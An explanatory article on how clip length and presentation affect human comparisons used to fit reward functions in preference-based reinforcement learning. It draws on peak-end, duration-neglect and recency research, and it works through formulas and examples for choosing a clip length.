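# Clip length and presentation when people compare an agent's behaviour for reinforcement learning

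## How people's comparisons of clips become a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, on people's judgements about its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces those numbers, called the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and an agent can score highly on a rough definition without doing what the designer intended. But a person watching the robot can usually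 tell which of two attempts is better.

In preference-based methods, people watch two recorded clips of the agent and say which is better. A program fits a reward function to many such answers, and the agent trains on that function instead of a handwritten one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers from 2011. The modern procedure, with neural networks and short video clips, comes from Christiano and colleagues. The survey treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the wider category, which also includes ratings, corrections and written comments.

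A rater's answer depends on what they noticed in each clip and still remember when choosing. The reward function is fitted to these answers, so the agent trains on the rater's memory errors as well as their preferences.

### The loop

At every time step the agent is in some state, such as the positions of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. The software records these states and actions and cuts out consecutive stretches, called segments or clips, which the rater usually sees as short videos. A clip's length is counted in time steps, so its duration in seconds depends on the frame rate. For example, a 50-step clip lasts two seconds at 25 steps a second.

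A query is one request to compare two clips. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the rater can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. The database records a tie as half a vote for each clip and leaves out the "can't compare" answers. A program then adjusts the reward function to fit all the answers so far, the agent trains on the adjusted function, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. In the 2017 system, the agent acted, raters compared clips, and the program fitted the reward function all at the same time. Other implementations alternate between these steps, but the rater sees the same thing either way.

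*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains that a thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, too many for people to label, so methods use a fixed number of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each of their simulated robot tasks. They fitted several reward functions side by side and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the functions disagreed most.

### The formula and the loss

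To get from choices to numbers, the program needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. First comes a score for each clip, its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the segment, $H$ its length, and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ the reward that the current reward function assigns to the state and action at step $t$. The probability that the rater prefers clip A to clip B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

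$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and the higher-scoring clip's chance approaches 100 percent as the gap widens. In chess, a difference in rating points likewise corresponds to a chance of winning.

For example, a rater might compare two clips of a walking robot, each four steps long. In clip A the robot walks steadily and then slows down, and the current reward function gives its steps 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, for a partial return of 2.0. In clip B the robot stumbles until one good stride at the end, and its steps get 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for a partial return of 1.0. The partial returns differ by 1, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 percent.

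The fitting consists of changing the reward function until such predictions match the recorded answers as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the votes: 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 for B, one half each for a tie. If the rater picks clip A, as the formula predicts, the loss on this comparison is 0.31. If the rater picks B it is 1.31, and the program has a stronger reason to revise its numbers.

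The formula uses only the sum of a clip's rewards, so a vote for clip B pushes up the reward of each of its four steps equally, including the stumbles, and pushes down the reward of each step in clip A. Only other comparisons, in which the stumbles appear without the fine stride, can show which step led to the vote.

Clip length affects the predicted preference in two more ways. First, adding the same positive constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when both clips have the same number of steps, but it favours the longer clip when they differ. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes equal lengths. Second, longer clips make the predicted preference stronger. If A is better than B by 0.25 per step, four steps give a gap of 1 and a 73 percent preference for A, while sixteen steps give a gap of 4 and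 a 98 percent preference. The formula therefore implies that longer clips with the same difference per step should be much easier to tell apart, but whether people find them easier has to be tested by experiment. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps the predicted preference from exceeding 95 percent, however large the gap.

### What the sum takes for granted

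The partial return is a demanding model of a person, because it assumes that the rater notices every step, values it independently of the steps around it, remembers all those values until the end, and adds them up with equal weight. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, describe these assumptions in an appendix and concede that the sum is popular more for its "simplicity and mathematical convenience" than for any psychological evidence. Christiano and colleagues had noted in a footnote that equal weights assume the rater doesn't care when things happen in a clip, and that other weights would also have been reasonable.

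*PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) still use the sum to fit their reward functions. *SP3O* (2026) describes it as the assumption behind most existing work, but one that Knox and colleagues have challenged because people also care about the state the agent is in when a clip ends.

Using the formula doesn't require believing that raters literally add up rewards. Random errors make their choices noisier, and the formula already allows for noise. Errors that always run in the same direction are worse, because collecting more answers only repeats them. Some of these errors may still average out if the software cuts clips at arbitrary points, because the same movement then falls early in one clip and late in another. That doesn't help with events that always sit in the same place, such as a fall that ends the episode.

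Research on memory suggests several possible lapses of this kind. One is the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, an experiment with hands in cold water, is a standard demonstration. A rater who followed the rule strictly, averaging the best step and the last one, would score clip A at 0.45 and clip B at 0.8. The rater would therefore pick the stumbling robot, and the fitting program would raise the reward for stumbling.

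Duration neglect is the finding that how long an episode lasted has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare two accounts of such judgements. In the first, people add up the experience over time, giving equal weight to equal units of time, which is equivalent to the partial return. Fredrickson and Kahneman favour the second, in which people average a few remembered snapshots and give most moments no weight. When two clips have the same length, neglecting their total duration can't affect which one people choose. But people can still overlook how much of a clip the robot spent stumbling, since five bad steps leave much the same snapshot as twenty.

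People can give extra weight to what they saw last (the recency effect) or first (the primacy effect). Kaufmann and colleagues think the beginning or end of a clip might influence choices between videos.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to raters. In the classic experiments, people reported how pleasant or painful an episode felt, whereas a rater judges whether a robot did well, usually without much feeling either way. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, which reviews the conditions for the peak-end rule, notes that the evidence is weaker for everyday episodes of low emotional intensity, which is a reason to doubt a strong effect on clips. It also notes that peaks and ends predict judgements best when people give them soon after the episode. Raters answer within seconds, which makes a strong effect more likely.

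### Recency within a clip and between clips

"What the rater saw last" can mean either the end of a clip or the second of two clips. Designers can address both, but the remedies differ.

Recency bias gives the final steps of a clip more weight than the early ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, imitate it with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a human rater. In their myopic version, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it. The first step therefore has 73 percent of the last step's weight in a four-step clip, but less than 1 percent in a fifty-step clip. If human memory fades in a similar way, the problem grows with clip length.

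Recency between clips favours the second clip as a whole, however it ends, and occurs only when the clips play one after the other. Such order effects can favour either the first or the second option. Fechner observed in 1860 that when people compare two weights, the order in which they lift them affects their judgement, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys that received two offers in turn chose less accurately and leaned towards the second. *First Is Best* found the opposite in people, who associated the first of two options more readily with "better", although their stated preferences showed no such bias.

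The same person can both give less weight to early events and favour whichever option came first. Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, had people watch two streams of coins in turn, then choose one to keep. The right strategy was to add up the coins in each stream, as an ideal rater would add up the rewards in each clip. The experimenters fitted each person's choices with separate terms for the fading of early coins and for a bias towards the first stream. Fading without order bias best described the largest group, but three participants showed both.

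A designer can cancel order bias between clips on average by randomising which clip comes first, or avoid it by playing the clips side by side. Neither step removes recency bias within a clip, because raters can still give more weight to the end of each one. To reduce that bias, the designer has to shorten the clip, let the rater watch it again, or collect judgements before the rater forgets the early part.

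### The choices a designer has to make

Anyone who collects comparisons has to settle at least these points:

- How long the clips run, anywhere from a single step to a whole episode.
- Whether the two clips play simultaneously or in turn. The interface in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), which serves to compare generated videos and not agents, lets annotators do either.
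- Whether the rater gets a single viewing or can loop, replay and scrub, that is, move back and forth along the recording. Annotators in *Just Do It!?* (2025) could step forward and backward through the recorded actions and screenshots of agents that operate a computer.
- Whether the rater sees a summary or a computed score besides the raw recording, or in place of it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes furthest here: the experimenters taught people to work out the "biggest possible final score" of each path and to compare paths by that number.
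- Whether the answer concerns the whole clip or single moments in it. In *RoboWorM* (2026) the video pauses every three seconds for a score.

Length is probably the hardest of these to choose, because there are good reasons to make clips both longer and shorter. A very short clip shows too little for the rater to do more than guess whether a robot that tips forward for half a second is about to fall or start running. Kaufmann and colleagues note that longer clips give more context but make credit assignment harder, because one vote covers more steps and it is harder to work out which of them mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also acknowledges that shorter segments ease this difficulty, though it uses whole episodes.

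More data can ease the credit problem, though collecting it takes more work. More answers of the same kind don't solve the separate problem of memory. The longer the clip, the more a rater has to remember, and the more easily one striking moment or a good finish can shape their judgment of the whole. How long can a clip be before forgetting outweighs the benefit of added context, and how much can a different presentation raise that limit?

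## Laboratory experiments on how people judge episodes they have watched or lived through

Raters usually feel little about the clips they compare, so for each experiment it matters whether people lived through the episode or only assessed it, and how long the episode lasted.

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students plotless films, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier, a puppy with a flower) and some very unpleasant (an amputation, a man being drowned). Each film had a long version of 64 to 125 seconds and a short version, roughly its first third, of 21 to 41 seconds. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall. Fredrickson and Kahneman defined the peak as the most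 extreme slider reading and the end as the average reading over the last ten seconds.

The overall judgements correlated strongly with the slider readings and only weakly with the length of the film. For pleasant films, the correlation was 0.78 with peak and end combined and 0.13 with duration. For unpleasant films, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.25. When Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for peak and end, duration's correlation fell to about zero for both kinds of film. The students did notice the difference in length, and estimated that the long versions were about twice as long as the short ones. The long versions of two pleasant films, the puppy and waves on a beach, got lower overall scores than the short versions, even though nearly all of the extra footage was still pleasant.

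These results are better evidence for duration neglect than for a special role of the end. With the unpleasant films, the end added nothing to the prediction once the peak was known, and the two were so closely correlated (0.91) that the data could hardly separate their effects. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each film and found that it added no new information, which suggests that a plain average would have predicted the judgements about as well. This matters a great deal for reward fitting, because a rater who judges by average reward will rank clips of equal length in the same order as their total reward, or partial return, while a rater who goes by the peak and the end may not.

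In a second experiment, 96 students watched the same films and ranked them at the end of the session by how pleasant or unpleasant most people would find them. Only half knew about the ranking beforehand. The correlation between length and rated unpleasantness was 0.24 for those who knew and 0.12 for those who didn't, a marginally significant difference. Ranking from memory had a clearer effect on the pleasant films, with the puppy film ranked higher and the waves film lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculate that people who hadn't expected the question judged the idea of each film more than what they had felt while watching it. People who label clips are more like the students who knew about the ranking, because they know the question in advance.

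*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* reports the founding experiment most like a query, because participants chose between two episodes. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt but less. Half had the long trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

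The better ending seems to explain why people chose the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points (on a scale from 0 to 14) during the extra half minute, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. The running discomfort ratings didn't create the effect, because in a repeat of the experiment without them, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Seventeen of the original 32 could say afterwards that the long trial had lasted longer, but people's beliefs about duration were almost unrelated to their choices. The experimenters concluded that duration neglect is a matter of attention, in that people have the information but don't use it.

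The medical studies used much longer episodes. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, which lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found that the total pain patients remembered correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

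The attending doctors and nurses also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. According to *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, their judgements also depended on the worst and final moments, and not on duration. Like people who rate clips, the doctors and nurses were judging something they had watched. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman recount, people only read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during an unpleasant experience of 15 to 35 minutes, and judged how bad it had been. They thought the series 2-5-8-4 was less bad than 2-5-8, even though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings together explained 94 percent of the variation in the judgements. The effect evidently doesn't require strong feelings, although a short row of numbers makes the peak and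 the last value unusually easy to pick out.

All the colonoscopy results so far were correlations. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to the normal procedure or to one with a milder ending, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Average pain in the last three minutes was 1.7 out of 10 with the milder ending and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 with the milder ending and 4.9 without it, a difference of 0.5 points. Reducing pain by 0.8 points for the last three minutes of a 27-minute procedure would lower the average by only about 0.1, so the ending seems to have affected the ratings more than its length would predict. This comparison is rough because the two scales differed and the group with the milder ending also reported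 slightly less pain earlier on.

In the same trial, pain at the end predicted remembered discomfort about as well as pain at the start, and less well than average or peak pain. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes, 0.32 with pain in the first three minutes and 0.10 with duration. A better ending can apparently improve a memory somewhat, even though most of what people remember comes from the rest of the episode.

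### Later tests and the limits of the rule

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from studies of this kind. Peak and end together correlated 0.58 with later judgements (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), accounting for about a third of the variation. Peak and end predicted judgements better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend, and duration had essentially no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted judgements about as well as peak and end.

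The meta-analysis confirms that peaks and ends predict judgements, but not that people rely on them. An episode with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too, so people may be judging by the average. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to move the same event from the beginning of an episode to the end and see whether the judgement changes.

Researchers also disagree about whether people give endings extra weight. *Questioning the End Effect* (Tully and Meyvis, 2016) argues that they don't inherently do so. Earlier work by Fredrickson, which Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise, suggests that the effect may depend on whether people expect the experience to continue. People talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed they wouldn't meet again judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last conversation.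 The last conversation had no such influence on those who expected to continue another day.

If that holds for clips, it matters where the software cuts them. A clip that stops with the robot on the floor has an ending in Fredrickson's sense, but one that stops in mid-stride doesn't, because the rater can see that the robot would have kept walking.

The rule also does worse for episodes made up of many events. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study in which people from three national samples reconstructed their previous day. Their average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Days are long and emotionally mild as well as varied, so it's hard to say which feature is responsible. Mildness alone doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Mental effort and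 discomfort*, where people did a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each contributed separately to remembered effort and discomfort, while the total predicted neither.

According to the same review of boundary conditions, people stop relying on peak and end after somewhere between three and seven weeks, when general knowledge about the event replaces memory of its details. Raters judge clips much sooner than that, so the wording of the question is more relevant to labelling. Back (2025) and co-authors compared people's momentary well-being with their later summaries of it and found that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific. They suggest that the choice of question could be used to reduce these effects. A labelling project could try this by asking which robot walked more steadily instead of which clip was better, though judging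 a robot's gait is very different from judging one's own week.

*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule by having people annotate only the stretches of a recording where their feelings probably changed sharply.

### Video quality

The closest laboratory match to clip rating is video compression testing, in which engineers show viewers short clips and ask them to score how good the picture looks. The viewers don't have to feel anything about the picture. They know the question in advance, and in many tests they watch two clips before answering. Clips of an agent differ in that a viewer needs to see a movement develop before judging it, whereas blur is visible in every frame.

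Some of these tests also compare the same event occurring early and late, which the pain studies mostly do not. Aldridge and colleagues had viewers rate 30-second sequences with compression faults in different places. A fault in the last ten seconds lowered the score by about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than an identical fault in the first ten. Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, also found that viewers rated 30-second videos lower when the worst stretch came last. How long a fault lasted had little influence, and the best predictor of the rating was how bad the picture got at its worst. So duration neglect and the strong effect of the peak also appear when people are only assessing a picture. *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) reports a recency effect for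 speech recordings as well.

Hands and Avons also found that the recency effect disappeared from viewers' overall ratings when they rated the picture continuously while watching. This is a little surprising, because adding or removing running ratings made no obvious difference to the overall pattern in the pain and film studies. Perhaps viewers of a dull test sequence don't form a firm opinion of the early part unless they have to express it, while people with a hand in cold water form one anyway. The abstract doesn't settle this. In practice, having viewers answer the question as they watch may prevent recency, though telling them the question in advance doesn't seem to.

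One drawback of continuous ratings is that people are slow to adjust them. Pinson and Wolf's *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies* reports that viewers took six to eight seconds to move the slider to the right place after a sudden change from poor to excellent video. In the speech experiments, listeners needed about 10 seconds to register a large drop in quality and about 30 to register a large improvement. A slider is therefore of little use for locating a fault within a five-second clip.

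Pinson and Wolf mainly wanted to compare continuous ratings with ratings given at the end. They took clips from six earlier experiments, mostly eight or nine seconds long, and had 20 new viewers rate them continuously with a slider. The slider's position at the end of each clip correlated 0.94 with the scores from the original experiments, most of which had asked for a single judgement after the clip. This may be because viewers judge a clip by how it ends, or because quality changes little in eight or nine seconds, in which case the slider's position at any moment would have matched the scores about as well. Pinson and Wolf also estimate that footage affects a viewer's rating for only about 15 seconds after it is shown.

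Pinson and Wolf also noticed that when viewers scored both clips of a pair, some seemed to enter the two scores the wrong way round. For one pair, the difference between the two scores clustered around +77 for most viewers but was −75 for one. They call such switches fairly common. People comparing two clips of an agent could make the same mistake, and changing the clip length would not correct it.

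Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, covered a wider range of lengths. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds taken from it. To derive the overall ratings from the continuous ones, Hamberg and de Ridder needed a formula in which the weight of each moment falls exponentially with the time since it occurred, the same general shape as in a myopic teacher.

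*On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested how shortening clips affects people's judgements. Twenty-four students watched an original video and a distorted copy, one after the other, at lengths of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Accuracy was measured by the gap between their scores for the two. The gap was significantly smaller at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10 seconds, and it did not differ significantly among those three longer durations. The effect was small and appeared mainly when the distortion was moderate. With heavy distortion 1.5 seconds was enough, and with the faintest distortion even 10 seconds helped little.

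The students also named the shortest clip length they had felt confident judging. Twelve chose 5 seconds, eight chose 3 and one chose 1.5. Nobody chose 10 seconds, the length international guidelines recommend. Mercer Moss and colleagues suggest 5 seconds as a new standard for tests like theirs.

They also review an earlier experiment with clips of up to four minutes. Viewers rated clips of 60, 120 and 240 seconds higher in quality than clips of 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The researchers suggested that people watching a long clip get interested in the content and stop looking for faults. The review also reports that viewers tend to look at the same part of the picture for the first two or three seconds of a scene and then look in different places. Raters of longer clips may therefore disagree partly because they have looked at different parts of the picture.

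### From the laboratory to clips of different lengths

Research on peaks and ends offers little evidence about clips of one to two seconds, because the "end" alone lasted ten seconds in Fredrickson and Kahneman's work and three minutes in the colonoscopy studies. If earlier footage keeps its influence for about 15 seconds, as Pinson and Wolf estimate, a rater should have little trouble remembering the start of a two-second clip. At 25 steps a second, the myopic teacher in B-Pref gives the start of such a clip almost no weight, but nothing in the human data suggests that people forget nearly that fast.

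One striking moment, such as the worst thing in a clip, could still dominate a rater's judgement even if the rater remembers the rest. There is better evidence, however, that short clips give raters too little information. Mercer Moss and colleagues found only a small loss at 1.5 seconds, but this probably understates the problem because they deliberately chose videos that looked much the same throughout, so the extra seconds showed viewers little that was new. With a robot, the extra seconds may show whether it recovers from a stumble.

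The evidence on recency is most direct for clips of ten seconds to a minute, because video-quality experiments at these lengths placed the same fault at different points in the clip. At 30 seconds there is clearly a recency effect of about half a point out of five, which would reverse a comparison only between clips that are otherwise fairly close. I can only guess from scattered results that the effect starts somewhere between 10 and 30 seconds, because the experiments at 10 seconds and below didn't test it properly.

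Duration neglect may distort judgements as much in this range, since the length of a fault hardly affected ratings of 30-second videos. People may therefore judge two clips about the same even when their partial returns are very different.

For whole episodes lasting several minutes, the medical trial is partly reassuring because average pain predicted memory better than the peak or the end did, which is roughly what fitting a reward function to sums requires. But patients feel pain throughout a colonoscopy whether or not they are paying attention, while someone watching a recording can miss things. The higher scores for videos of a minute or more suggest that viewers do miss things. Endings are also more likely to matter in whole episodes, because these often stop for a reason, such as a fall or a completed task, and the rater will recognise them as finished.

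Comparing two such episodes is harder still, because the rater has to remember the first while watching several minutes of the second. Mercer Moss and colleagues consider it better to have viewers score longer clips one at a time, because limited working memory makes sequential pairs less effective.

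## Mathematical models of the trade-off between short and long clips

Few of the laboratory experiments varied only clip length, so they can't show the length at which the harm from forgetting starts to outweigh the benefit of context. A mathematical model can vary length alone, but the accuracy of its results depends on its assumptions about the rater.

### Weighted scores

The partial return counts every step of a clip equally. To describe a rater who remembers some steps better than others, each step needs its own weight:

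$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \, r_t$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in the clip (the $H$ of the earlier formula), $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that step. If every weight is 1, the score $S$ is the partial return. The Bradley–Terry model is the same as before, except that $S$ replaces the partial return.

For a rater with recency bias, the weights shrink towards the beginning of the clip:

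$$w_t = \gamma^{L-t}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The last step of a clip has weight 1, the step before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. Lee and colleagues use these weights for their myopic teacher, with $\gamma = 0.9$. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the same weights as one of five ways to make simulated labels less reliable.

The first half of a clip carries a share $\gamma^{L/2}/(1+\gamma^{L/2})$ of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 37 percent for a 10-step clip and about 7 percent for a 50-step clip. The weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so this rater counts at most ten steps' worth of reward, however long the clip is.

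At 25 steps a second, human memory probably fades far more slowly than this. Vestergaard and Schultz measure fading in seconds instead, and one of their simulations uses a time constant of 21 seconds, over which an event loses about 63 percent of its weight. With that value, recency would hardly matter in a two-second clip but would matter a great deal in a one-minute clip. The first half would carry 49 percent of the weight in a two-second clip, 44 percent in a ten-second clip and 19 percent in a one-minute clip.

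People make mistakes of the kind this model predicts. In Vestergaard and Schultz's choice experiment, one stream of coins contained only some of the coins in the other, so it was always worth less. Many of the participants still tended to choose the poorer stream when its coins grew larger and those in the richer stream grew smaller. Participants whose choices implied a longer time constant made this mistake less often.

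Yashiro and Motoyoshi (2020), in *Peak-at-end rule*, fitted the same exponential weights to a task that didn't involve money or feelings. Ten observers saw eight striped patches one after another and reported whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.75 when the tilts varied little and 0.80 when they varied more, so the first four patches carried only 24 to 29 percent of the weight. Strongly tilted patches had extra influence when they came late and too little when they came early. If raters judge clips the same way, they will give too much weight to a robot's fall near the end of a clip and too little to the same fall near the beginning.

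The peak-end rule doesn't make that distinction. As a score it is

$$S_{\text{PE}}(\sigma) = \frac{\max_t r_t + r_L}{2},$$

which puts half the weight on the best step, wherever it falls, half on the last step, and none on the rest. (If a clip's most intense moment is a bad one, its worst step takes the place of the best.) Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, keep only the peak. Their simulated agent chooses repeatedly between two options and remembers just the best result it has had from each, and a few lucky results early on can leave it stuck with the worse option. They also approximate how a remembered maximum grows. If results follow an exponential distribution, the typical maximum after $n$ tries is proportional to $\ln n$. For clips whose steps were independent in this way, going from 10 to 50 steps would multiply the expected sum by 5 but the typical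 peak by only 1.7. So the peak becomes a poorer guide to the sum as the clip gets longer.

It isn't clear which of these formulas describes people best. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* tested several against people's evaluations of sequences. A plain average predicted the evaluations better than the peak and end did, but the researchers considered it unrealistic because people would have to remember every event, however long the sequence. They then tried models that use only a recent window of events, followed by models that discount events gradually, which can also capture the lasting effect of a striking early event.

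### A preference reversal, and what shortening does to it

Suppose a rater compares two ten-step clips. In clip A, the reward is 6 at each of the first nine steps and 2 at the last. In clip B, it is 2 at each of the first eight steps, then 9, then 5. Clip A could show a robot that walks well and trips at the end, and clip B one that shuffles for most of the clip and then walks well.

Clip A has the higher total reward, 56 to 30. Clip B has the higher peak-end score, 7 to 4, because its peak is 9 and its end is 5, while A's peak is 6 and its end is 2. A strict peak-end rater therefore chooses B, which has little more than half of A's total reward. This is a mistake only if total reward is the right standard. Cojuharenco's *Lay intuitions about overall evaluations of experiences* cites a 1997 paper by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin that sets out assumptions under which adding up every moment is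 correct.

Cutting both clips in half gives the following scores.

| | Sum, A | Sum, B | Peak-end, A | Peak-end, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clips | 56 | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| First halves | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Second halves | 26 | 20 | 4 | 7 |

With the shorter clips, the rater judges the first halves correctly but still gets the second halves wrong. The mistake is smaller, because the rater passes over a clip that is better by 6 points instead of one that is better by 26. However, the project has to pay for two answers instead of one.

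In practice, the software often pairs clips from different moments. If it shows the first half of A with the second half of B, the rater again chooses wrongly, because A's clip has the higher sum (30 against 20) but the lower peak-end score (6 against 7). The rater therefore chooses wrongly in two of the four possible pairings of A's halves with B's halves, both times because of the same burst of good walking in B.

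Cutting the clips further, to two steps, lets the peak-end rater get every matched pair right in this example, including the last one, where B is better by 14 to 8. But a peak-end rater can still misjudge other two-step clips. It prefers rewards of 1 and 6 to rewards of 5 and 5, although 5 and 5 have the higher sum. The error is certain to disappear only when a clip is a single step, because then the peak, the end and the sum are the same number, but a single step shows the rater almost nothing about where the movement is going.

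A rater with recency bias handles this example better. With $\gamma = 0.9$, clip A scores 35.1 and clip B 22.3, so the rater chooses correctly. The choice reverses only when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.66, which is lower than the average values Yashiro and Motoyoshi found. A good finish isn't enough to reverse it unless the rater also ignores most of the nine good steps.

The rewards in this example also change more abruptly than in most simulated robot tasks. When rewards change gradually, a clip with a high peak and a good end usually has a high sum too, so the two scores disagree less often. They are most likely to disagree in tasks with sudden events, such as falls, collisions or goals.

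### A bound with a best clip length

These scores describe only the drawback of long clips, but finding the best length also requires modelling a drawback of short ones. Assmus, Zhang and Ying do this in *SP3O*, which introduces a method for training an agent directly on comparisons of clips, without first fitting a reward function.

Their rater scores each clip by adding up the rewards of all steps but the last, then adding a guess at the reward the agent would collect from the last step onwards if it carried on in the same way. This responds to the objection by Knox and colleagues that people also care how a clip ends. In a race to a goal, for instance, the rater prefers a clip in which the robot approaches the goal to one in which it moves away, even if the robot's average distance from the goal is the same in both.

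Proposition 1 of the paper limits the error in estimating, from a set of clips, how well the agent's current behaviour scores on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

The symbols are:

- $L$, the number of steps in each clip.
- $N$, the total number of steps the rater watches before each update of the agent.
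- $\delta$, the accepted chance that the bound fails.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor. Here it reduces the value of *future* rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. It has nothing to do with the recency weights above, although both use the same letter.
- $\nu$, the largest mistake the rater can make about the reward still to come when the clip ends.

The first term is the sampling error. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of $n$ independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the range of the measurements. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the factor in front. The number of clips is $n = N/(2L)$, presumably because raters watch them in pairs. Longer clips use up the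 watching budget faster, so there are fewer to average over.

The second term comes from the rater's guess about future rewards. These rewards begin $L-1$ steps after the start of the clip, so discounting multiplies the guess's error by $\gamma^{L-1}$. A longer clip replaces more of the guess with behaviour that the rater has seen. Adding more clips doesn't reduce this error, because under the proof's assumptions all the guesses could be wrong in the same direction.

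With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 2$, the bound is lowest for clips of about 23 steps when $N = 10{,}000$ and about 36 steps when $N = 100{,}000$. Ten times as much viewing therefore justifies clips that are about 50 percent longer. The exact length matters little, since for $N = 10{,}000$ any length from 15 to 35 steps keeps the bound within 8 percent of its minimum.

The rater's error matters much more. With $N = 10{,}000$, the best length is 34 steps if $\nu$ is 5, and 15 steps if $\nu$ is 1. If $\nu$ is 0.5, the bound is lowest for a single step, because a rater who predicts the future that well needs to see very little of it. To use the formula, a designer would have to know how badly raters misjudge what happens next, which surely varies with the task. The formula is also a worst-case bound, and the length that minimises it may not minimise the actual error.

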